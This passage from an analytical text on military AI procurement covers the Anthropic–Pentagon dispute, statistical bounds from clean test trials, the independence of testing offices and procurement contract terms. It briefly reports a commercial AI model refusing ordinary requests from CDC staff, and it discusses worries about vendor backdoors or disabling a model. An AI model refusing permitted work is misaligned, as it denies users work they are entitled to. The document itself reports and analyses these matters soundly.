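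The Pentagon held that a private company must not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Michael was also worried that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the appeal ruling. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that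 use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here."

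Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The law in that case concerns an adversary who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier that argues openly about its contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

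The part of the ruling most useful for judging a vendor's word is about what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery. Michael's four-page memo had warned that Claude might contain backdoors and that the company might disable it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's head of public sector declared that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A vendor's statement in its own defence is usually weak evidence, but the government had a strong motive to disprove this one and offered no rebuttal. Its lawyers said instead that their real concern was what Anthropic might secretly put into the next version.

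The memo's weakness, which the previous chapter's calculations would predict, was that Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence, not Michael, to assess the risk before the department labels a supplier. Michael finished his assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. A second official with no part in the negotiations might have reached the same view, but that view would have counted for more.

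The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the label during the case, weighing what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Her worry is fair, but it applies to every vendor of such models. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

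On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It applied a broader law from 2018, which required only a risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by Bot Mutiny, and accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. It reasoned that the lack of a remote off switch didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones for ever. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should imply deception. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, the next vendor would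 have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower one. The judges also asked different questions about trust. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would act in bad faith and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority asked something closer to whether the Pentagon could rely on future versions of Claude to do anything lawful it wanted, and a completely honest vendor can fail that test.

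Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

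On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". On 20 November the request still appeared to be pending, and the label under the 2018 law stands until the court grants it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

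### A safeguard or a private veto?

One argument for vendor limits is that the developers have watched the model fail, and the buyer mostly hasn't. Their saying that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill is like an aircraft maker stating a plane's maximum safe speed, which nobody would call a veto over air operations. The limit also gives the vendor a reason to investigate failures honestly, because it can act on what it finds.

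Those who see a veto argue that it lacks accountability. Voters can remove a government, and courts can review what it does, but few people outside Anthropic have any say in its usage policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael's account of the December meeting illustrates the problem, since a commander under attack shouldn't have to telephone a company for permission. A different company might also choose much worse limits, perhaps to please another government.

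Both sides have a point, but Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare is easier to defend than its limit on surveillance. The warfare limit rests mainly on how well Claude works, which Anthropic is well placed to judge and the Pentagon could test for itself. The surveillance limit rests partly on the view that the law is out of date. Anthropic may be right, but legislators should decide that, and expertise in building models gives a company no special authority on it. Anthropic is still entitled to say what it won't sell. The Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

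The argument about a veto also overstates what the restrictions could do. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Pentagon's systems and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have found out if an official had broken the rules. The policy is therefore a poor veto, but also a poor safeguard, because it works only if the buyer keeps its word. It works even less well if competitors accept any lawful use, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns. A vendor's refusal can delay a bad decision and make it public, but it can't replace a law or a tester with the power to refuse approval.

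### Evidence that would justify trust

To judge how candid a vendor is, a buyer could first ask for its list of known failures, then have an outside team test the product without seeing the list. If the team finds 20 serious failures and 18 were on the list, the vendor knows its product well and has been open about it. If only 3 were, the vendor either didn't know about the others or didn't mention them. The buyer may not be able to tell which, but either is a reason to test much more before relying on the product.

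To do this, the outside team needs to be able to run the exact version the military will use, on footage the vendor has never seen, and should report to the buyer without asking the vendor's permission. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, so that vendors know before they start building.

Vendors need to tell buyers about updates in time for them to act. For the launcher tool, the vendor would tell the army what it had changed and why, and the army would run the old and new versions on the same footage before switching. If the new version finds more launchers in snow but mistakes twice as many lorries for launchers, the army can keep the old one. The integrator needs the same notice, because even a small change to the timestamp format could bring the stale boxes back.

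The hardest evidence to get about a vendor is its record of reporting defects. In 2025 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. This counts only a little in the company's favour, because a customer will always notice a refusal. A better test is how the vendor handled a defect that the customer would never have found, such as a drop in accuracy in snow that only the developers had measured. The buyer should ask when the vendor discovered the defect, when it told its customers, and whether it was trying to win a contract at the time.

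## What does a tester's approval prove?

A buyer who suspects that a vendor is keeping quiet about a defect can ask someone else to look for it. Militaries use two main kinds of testers. Developmental testers work with the engineers while the system is being developed, to find out which parts work and whether they meet the specification. Operational testers give the whole system to ordinary troops to see whether it helps them do their job in conditions resembling combat.

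Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. Suppose the specification for the launcher tool requires it to find 90% of launchers in daylight video. If the tool finds 93%, it passes verification, but it fails validation if the enemy moves launchers only at night, and more daylight testing won't reveal that failure.

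With ordinary software, a tester can read the rules that programmers wrote and try each one, but nobody wrote a rule for what a launcher looks like. Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter them, and a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Testers can still prove some properties mathematically. For example, they might prove that a drone will never release a weapon outside a set area, as long as it knows its own position. But nobody can define a launcher's appearance precisely enough to prove that a box contains one, so testers have to try the tool on examples and count its mistakes.

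The value of a tester's approval depends heavily on the examples used in the test, because a model can score well on examples it has already seen without being able to handle new ones. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI, developers teach the model with training data and adjust its settings with validation data. Developers and testers share a test dataset so that both measure the same thing. Testers also keep an independent dataset that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in training.

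A good score on unseen examples measures only the model. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not match operational performance, and the manual requires testers to try the model inside the full system, with its operators. As issued, the manual doesn't cover generative AI, the category that includes Claude, and leaves it for a later version, when testing methods are more mature.

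### What 300 clean trials are worth

Suppose the launcher tool has a chance p of marking a harmless lorry as a launcher, and testers show it n lorries. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets every one right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

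p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes every trial, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and getting it down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Ten firings without a failure leave a bound of about 26%, though ten may sound respectable for an expensive missile. (The shortcut gives 30% here because it is less accurate for few trials.)

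The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this tool is good. A tool that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. One failure in the 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the testers would then need roughly 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to support "below 1%". Because a tester who dismisses a single failure as a camera fault improves the result considerably, someone should check that the camera really was faulty.

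A failure rate below 1% may still mean many false alarms. In the earlier example, drones filmed nearly 10,000 harmless vehicles a day, so at a 1% failure rate the operator would see about 100 of them marked as suspected launchers. The trials also have to be independent. If the testers take 300 frames from ten drone flights, and each flight follows one lorry down one road, they have closer to ten trials than 300.

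The Patriot air-defence system shows how easily tests can miss rare failures. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army tested it with a few live intercepts, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, according to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024). Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had lacked. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, one British and one American, killing three people.

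If there were 20,000 sorties, two shootdowns amount to a rate of 1 in 10,000. A test of 300 perfectly realistic flights would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one shootdown. Not every sortie passed near a Patriot battery, so the rate per encounter must have been higher, but a test with no shootdowns would still have been weak evidence that the system was safe for friendly pilots.

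### When the bound lapses

The 3/n rule assumes the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. If all 300 lorries were in dry country, the testers have run no trials in snow, so the failure rate there could be anything up to 100%. If 30 of the 300 were in snow, the bound for snow is about 10%, whatever the overall figure.

A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether good test results can justify using a system when nobody can explain how it reached them. The launcher tool might have learned to detect the deep tyre tracks that heavy launchers leave in dry soil. It would then do well in every test on dry soil but badly on tarmac, and the testers would not know unless they happened to test it there.

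Enemies can also disguise their vehicles to exploit the tool's weaknesses. Suppose a certain tarpaulin pattern makes the tool miss a launcher, and appears on one vehicle in 10,000. Testers who show the tool 3,000 vehicles have about a 26% chance of including one with that pattern. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every launcher, and the tool will then miss all of them, even though its software hasn't changed. Testers can try to fool the tool themselves, as the 2024 manual requires, but they can test only the tricks they think of.

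Updates cause a more routine problem, because each new model needs its own trials. If testers can manage 50 realistic trials a day, 3,000 trials take 60 days, so a vendor that updates its model every month will replace each version before its trials are finished. Rerunning old footage is quicker, but each time the testers explain a failure to the vendor, the developers can train the model for that footage, so testers need a supply of new footage. The 2024 manual allows the independent dataset to grow over time, though the stated aim of adding to it is to cover more realistic conditions.

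In CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same conditions, and fuller testing for a new design or a new kind of operation. That seems a sensible compromise, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in unexpected places, so even the faster route should include tests on some examples the developers have never seen. Cooke also warns that a system that tested well can fail six months later without any update, because conditions have changed. Catching such failures requires monitoring the system while it is in service.

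### Reliable for whom, and where?

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask how reliable a system is without specifying who is using it and for what. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* begins with the example of a rifle. A score from 0 to 1 for how rarely it jams would depend on the conditions, because the same rifle jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make an hour-old assessment useless. The user matters too, since a trained marine who keeps clearing sand from the breech will have fewer jams than a novice.

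Familiarity also matters, as it does for Wood's dog handlers, because people can't rely on a system they can't predict. An autonomous weapon also needs people to maintain it, arm it and fix its software in the field, and their skill affects how well it works. Wood therefore argues for comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, rather than comparing a machine's reliability with a human's.

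All this gives operational testers a good reason to use ordinary crews. If the vendor's engineers run the launcher tool during the test, the results show how it performs for engineers. All this also makes testing much more expensive. Three kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, day and night, and two levels of crew training make 48 combinations, and supporting "below 1%" separately for each would take 14,400 clean trials.

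Wood uses the argument against critics who say that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to be lawful. It proves less against them, because if a weapon can't tell fighters from civilians anywhere an army intends to use it, they can reject it for that army without claiming anything about its reliability in general. The argument could also lead people to blame users for everything. In one of Wood's examples, an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source it can find, strikes a civilian transmitter. Wood says the users were negligent to fire it where civilian transmitters were operating. That is fair if someone told them about the limitation. If the testers never tried the missile near a civilian transmitter, or left the result out of their report, some of the blame belongs to people earlier in the process.

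### Certification in place of control

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", the idea that a person should keep real control over each use of force. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing this standard with "meaningful human certification". Cummings argues that nobody agrees on what meaningful control is, and that people under pressure often exercise it badly. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Humans had control throughout, and one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

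Cummings proposes two layers of certification. A senior person would first certify that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The makers and the military would then have to prove, by rigorous testing against international standards, that the weapon can identify and engage that kind of target better than a human could. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. If a weapon could one day do the same for moving targets, Cummings believes militaries would be obliged to use it. Cummings would also end the US practice of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents, so that they would have more to lose if they certified a weapon carelessly.

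The proposal has people do the work when they have time to think, which is a real advantage over a pilot's half-second decision. But Cummings acknowledged that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2019, but the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook shows that the testing problem remains. Proving that a weapon is better than a human also takes many trials. If skilled pilots misidentify one target in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 error-free trials, in conditions as confusing as those over Iraq, to show that a weapon does at least as well.

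Boothby argues that when people make mistakes, others can usually find out why and learn from them, but with AI this may not be possible in time, or at all. A weapon that makes fewer errors than people on average could therefore keep repeating one that nobody understands.

Certifying a weapon also doesn't prevent people from aiming it at the wrong target. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had supplied the wrong coordinates. A fully certified weapon would still have hit the embassy. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but considers it clear who is accountable for them. Even a correct target can change after someone certifies it, for example when a family takes shelter there. Certification seems more convincing as an addition to human control than as a replacement. Either way,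 its value depends on whether the people who certify the weapon are free to refuse.

### What makes a tester independent?

A tester who depends on the programme's manager for money can lose it by finding too many faults. A tester who reports to that manager may see the findings cut down before they reach the minister. Without access to the actual system and the raw data, even a well-funded tester has to work from what the vendor chooses to provide. If the tester can neither publish the results nor delay the system, everyone else can ignore the results. Razin and Alexander recount that before 2003 there were reports of near misses between the Patriot and friendly aircraft, and that an unpublished report had predicted trouble. The Army and its main contractor still went on praising the system.

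The US Congress tried to provide this kind of independence in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. It created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms them, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. The military services run most operational tests, and the office oversees them. For live-fire tests, which examine how well a system and its crew survive attack, the office approves the plans and the number of items the services must buy for testing, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. The office can't cancel a weapon, and its influence comes largely from telling Congress and the public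 what went wrong.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended all its contractor support. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office would keep the functions the law requires.

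The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. Before the order the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. In a letter to Hegseth released in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cite GAO slides for a drop from 126 posts to 30. They put the overall reduction at about 74% of staff and almost 80% of the budget.

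The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on GAO's count of posts, the office had about three programmes per civilian before the order, nearly six just after it and nearly four in January 2026. These ratios understate the extra load, because the contractors had done part of the work. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more of them, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access for about two months to test data that a contractor managed. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The loss of data is stronger evidence of this than the staff's accounts of their workload, because remaining staff have an interest in saying that they are overworked.

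Fast-track programmes receive especially little attention. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the office got $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but that by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. Some of the office's staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid testing.

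Critics doubted the official reasons from the start. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicted that money wasted on faulty weapons would far exceed the savings. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the order was partly a response to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. If so, the office lost most of its staff partly because it was trying to do its job. The sources' claim is unproven, but according to the Office of Senator Warren, the Pentagon had still not given Congress the legally required analysis of the cuts by May 2026.

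In summer 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, also ordered 25 years of unclassified annual reports removed from its website, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. The official explanation is that adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports.

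That risk is real, since AI is good at combining scattered facts. But anyone who wanted the old reports has had years to copy them, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online. It found that the originals were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August, with no links to them. Removing the reports does little to keep them from a foreign intelligence service, though it does make them harder for American voters to find.

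Congress has pushed back by requiring the secretary, in its defence act for 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In June the office was still analysing its workload. Having 45 civilian posts is better than having 30, but the office issued its 2024 manual on testing AI less than six months before the cuts, and a much smaller staff now has to extend it to generative AI.

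### Britain's AI Model Arena

Britain has added a quicker kind of test at an earlier stage. The Ministry of Defence worked with the British company Advai to develop the AI Model Arena, a platform that can compare up to 100 models at once. The ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* lists performance, reliability, robustness and security as the qualities measured. Fawcett (2025), writing for Advai in *The AI Model Arena*, explains that vendors submit trained models through a common interface and that every model takes identical tests. The ministry then sees a leaderboard and a record of how each model fails.

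A competition for computer vision in autonomous swarming drones opened in September 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* schedules a first stage on the platform until 11 October, closer work with military users later that month, and a final stage in early 2027. The ministry judges vendors on how their models perform as well as on their written proposals. This is a clear improvement on the vendor's film of four perfect shots, because the vendor can't choose which attempts the buyer sees.

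But comparing so many models brings back a version of the same problem. If 100 models all had a true failure rate of 1%, about five of them would get through 300 trials without a failure by luck and finish at the top of the leaderboard. The ministry should test the winners again on data that none of the vendors has seen. The retest matters even more because vendors will use feedback to improve their scores.

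The Arena helps buyers screen systems, so it isn't really a counterpart to the American office. The ministry promises more comprehensive testing before deployment, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the platform will give "the same insight as more intensive review techniques". Advai doesn't depend on the competing vendors for the contract, but it does depend on a ministry that wants to adopt AI quickly. CSIS points out that the Arena isn't permanently established and has no set way to get its results to the people who check systems later. The Arena also has none of the legal protection that Congress gave the American office, although the events of 2025 showed how much damage a determined minister can do despite such protection.

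### A pass or a statement?

When the testing is over, someone has to sign something. Suppose testers have shown the launcher tool 3,360 harmless vehicles, and it has wrongly marked two of them. They could sign a pass stating, correctly, that the failure rate is below 0.2%. Or they could sign this:

| Conditions | Vehicles shown | Wrongly marked | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry country, day | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
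| Dry country, night | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Snow, day | 60 | 2 | 10% |
| Snow, night | 0 | None seen | Not tested |

Both failures happened in snow, where the tool got one vehicle in 30 wrong. At 10,000 vehicles a day, that would be over 300 false alarms. The pass doesn't show this, just as the skilled tester's figure of 90% didn't show the failures in snow. It also doesn't show that someone had to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, which isn't the tester's decision to make. The answer depends on what the army will do with the boxes, so someone with authority over that should decide before the test. Boothby suggests that states set such thresholds as national policy and have testers measure systems against them. A tester can then honestly sign a pass that states the threshold and the conditions.

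A simple pass has some merit. A busy commander will read one word but may not read forty pages, and a tester can use a long list of caveats to avoid blame for anything that goes wrong. Razin and Alexander also note that an operator and a regulator need different kinds of evidence. So the signed statement should be short enough to read before an operation, with the worst gap at the top and the details in an annex for the lawyers doing the legal review.

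Testers should record in their approval exactly which version of the model they tested, what kind of crew used it and how they tried to fool it. The approval should expire when the vendor changes the model. Whoever decides to field the tool should sign separately for any conditions that nobody tested, such as snow at night, so that there is a record of who made that decision.

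## What does careful procurement involve?

Testers are unlikely to try the launcher tool in snow unless somebody has asked for one that works in snow. The buyer makes this and many other decisions before testing starts. Goussac and Boulanin draw three requirements for buyers from international law and the principles governments have adopted for military AI. A state should question whether and why it needs the capability, keep an independent capacity to test what suppliers claim, and make clear who is responsible for each decision and who must pass information to whom.

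A typical purchase can be divided into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying the technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting bids, evaluating the bids and choosing one, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. With AI, these phases often overlap or repeat because a new version of the software can reopen questions the buyer had already settled.

### Buying the launcher tool

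Countries organise purchases differently, and Goussac and Boulanin don't say which signatures a purchase should require. The arrangement below is one way for an army buying the launcher tool to make sure an investigator could later find out who decided what.

| Phase | Record | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The problem, the alternatives and the reason for choosing AI | The senior officer whose units will use the tool |
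| Specification | Measurable requirements and conditions of use | The requirements manager, once testers and lawyers confirm that they can check them |
| Suppliers and bids | Invitation to bid, scoring rules, bidders' answers | The official running the competition |
| Evaluation and choice | Test report, legal advice, scores, objections | Testers and lawyers for their own findings; the programme's senior official for the choice |
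| Contract and delivery | Contract, version delivered, every later change | The contracting officer for the terms; a senior officer in the receiving organisation for the risks |
| Review | Results in service compared with the original need | An official who had no part in choosing the tool |

Suppose 100 enemy launchers got away last month. Analysts missed 30 in the drone video and spotted the other 70, but the order to fire on those came too late. A tool that finds 80% of the launchers that analysts miss would have found 24 more, and the army would still have had to hit them in time. Faster communications might do more good for less money. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to consider non-AI alternatives like this, and to ask whether the army could realistically use the tool within its legal obligations, policies and resources. The British Ministry of Defence has a similar rule in its main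 directive on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). If an AI component carries major risk or worse, officials should record why they chose AI over existing technology and get someone at the right level to agree.

Talking to vendors this early can help, because they know what is already on the market, but it can also let them shape what the military thinks it needs. A company that sells recognition software may well persuade an army that the 70 late shots were a recognition problem too.

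Next the buyer turns the need into requirements that testers can check and lawyers can put in a contract. "Finds launchers accurately" is too vague. A better requirement is "finds at least 80% of launchers and marks no more than 0.1% of harmless vehicles, in each of six listed conditions, on video from the army's own drones". The buyer also has to decide what the tool should do outside those conditions. In a blizzard, for instance, it could display a warning or stop drawing boxes. JSP 936 requires project teams to show that a system behaves safely outside its intended conditions and performs well within them.

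The army should measure its own analysts on the same video before it sets any limits. JSP 936 allows a team to argue that an AI system is acceptable if it carries no more risk than the people or technology it replaces, but the team can't make that argument without knowing how often people make mistakes. If analysts wrongly mark 0.05% of harmless vehicles, a limit of 0.1% would allow twice as many mistakes, about 10 a day instead of about 5 in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles.

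Lawyers can't supply the right threshold either. The law expects commanders to be reasonably certain of a target, but Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The ministry therefore has to choose the number. Otherwise a developer will, probably without knowing that the choice has legal consequences.

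When the army invites bids, the scoring rules matter as much as the requirements. Suppose the army gives 60 points for price, 30 for accuracy and 10 for record-keeping. One vendor gets full marks for price and accuracy but none for record-keeping, because its tool keeps no logs, and scores 90. Another earns 80% of the marks in every category and scores 80. The army then buys the first vendor's tool, which will leave no record of its role if it contributes to the destruction of a school bus.

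In the Lieber Institute's article on procurement, Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company, proposes two kinds of criteria. The army would exclude any product that didn't meet verifiable criteria for compliance with the law of war. It would give extra points for qualities such as explainability, robustness and auditability, so that companies have a commercial reason to invest in them. Extra points make sense for qualities that a product can have to a greater or lesser degree, but some minimum of auditability should be a condition for taking part, so that a targeting tool without usable logs can't win on price.

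When evaluating a tool, the buyer needs to know what is inside it as well as how it performs on test footage, because most AI developers build on other people's software and data. The Ministry of Defence tells its teams to make suppliers explain why such components don't undermine confidence in the result. It also requires a documented origin for all training and test data, partly to rule out enemy tampering. If the lawyer or the tester objects and the senior official overrules them, the file should contain the objection and the official's reasons.

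A careful army settles the contract while at least two bidders remain. Once it has announced a winner, that company has much less reason to accept a duty to repair its product.

At delivery, the project team hands the tool to people who had little say in choosing it. JSP 936 requires the senior officer responsible for AI in the receiving organisation to understand and accept the risk of using it. That officer needs a real chance to refuse the tool, because otherwise accepting the risk only shifts the blame to them.

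The last phase is a review, which returns to the 100 launchers. If the tool finds 24 more a month but the army still reaches only five of them in time, the vendor has met the specification but most of the army's problem remains. An official who championed the purchase might report the 24 and leave out the five, so someone else should write the review.

### Terms that a buyer can enforce

A specification protects the army only if the contract lets it act when the tool falls short. For the launcher tool, the contract could include these terms:

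- **Access for testing.** The army and its outside testers may run the version in service at any time, on footage they choose.
- **Notice of updates.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change and describes the new training data. The army may keep the old version for a year.
- **Error limits.** The limits in the specification apply separately to each condition.
- **Repair.** If the tool exceeds a limit, the vendor fixes it within a fixed time and at its own expense. The army may withhold payment until new tests show that the repair worked.
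- **Legal review.** The vendor supplies the documents that lawyers need, accepts further reviews after major changes, and makes the changes they require.
- **Continuity.** The army keeps access to the data, algorithms and models it needs to maintain the tool if the vendor closes or loses the contract.

Several of these terms have official support. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the Pentagon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when the military can't use a product in line with its ethical principles. JSP 936 recommends that contracts cover ownership of data and algorithms and access to them. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause covers what the military may do with a tool but doesn't specify how well the tool has to work.

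A vendor that has to pay to repair every defect that comes to light has a reason to hide defects. The contract can reduce this problem if, for example, the army shares the cost of repairing defects the vendor reports promptly, but charges the vendor the full cost plus a penalty for defects it knew about and hid. Proving what the vendor knew requires access to its internal test results, so the contract must also grant that access.

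The right to keep an old version is especially important when an army buys AI as a service, because the vendor continually updates the tool, usually through a cloud platform, and never delivers a finished product. Even keeping the old version for a year only postpones the switch, because the enemy's camouflage will eventually change too much for the old model to recognise.

Good terms also depend on bargaining power. A small army buying a popular product may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Large ministries can weaken their own position by letting each branch draft its own contracts. In the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), organisations across British defence report a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms" and a shortage of experts. The ministry acknowledges that this can duplicate work and frustrate suppliers. CSIS recommends that Britain redesign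 its contracts to fit how AI works.

### Legal reviews and the software they miss

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to the protocol has a duty when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". It must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For an attack drone, reviewers might conclude that the army could lawfully use it against warships at sea but not against vehicles in a town. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

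The duty has large gaps. Sari and Evans explain that it doesn't apply to a company that develops a weapon independently of any government. It also doesn't forbid a state from developing or owning something it could never lawfully use, although other treaties may. Britain carries out its first formal review when the ministry commits money to developing a capability. By then, a start-up that has built its product with investors' money may have made all the important design decisions.

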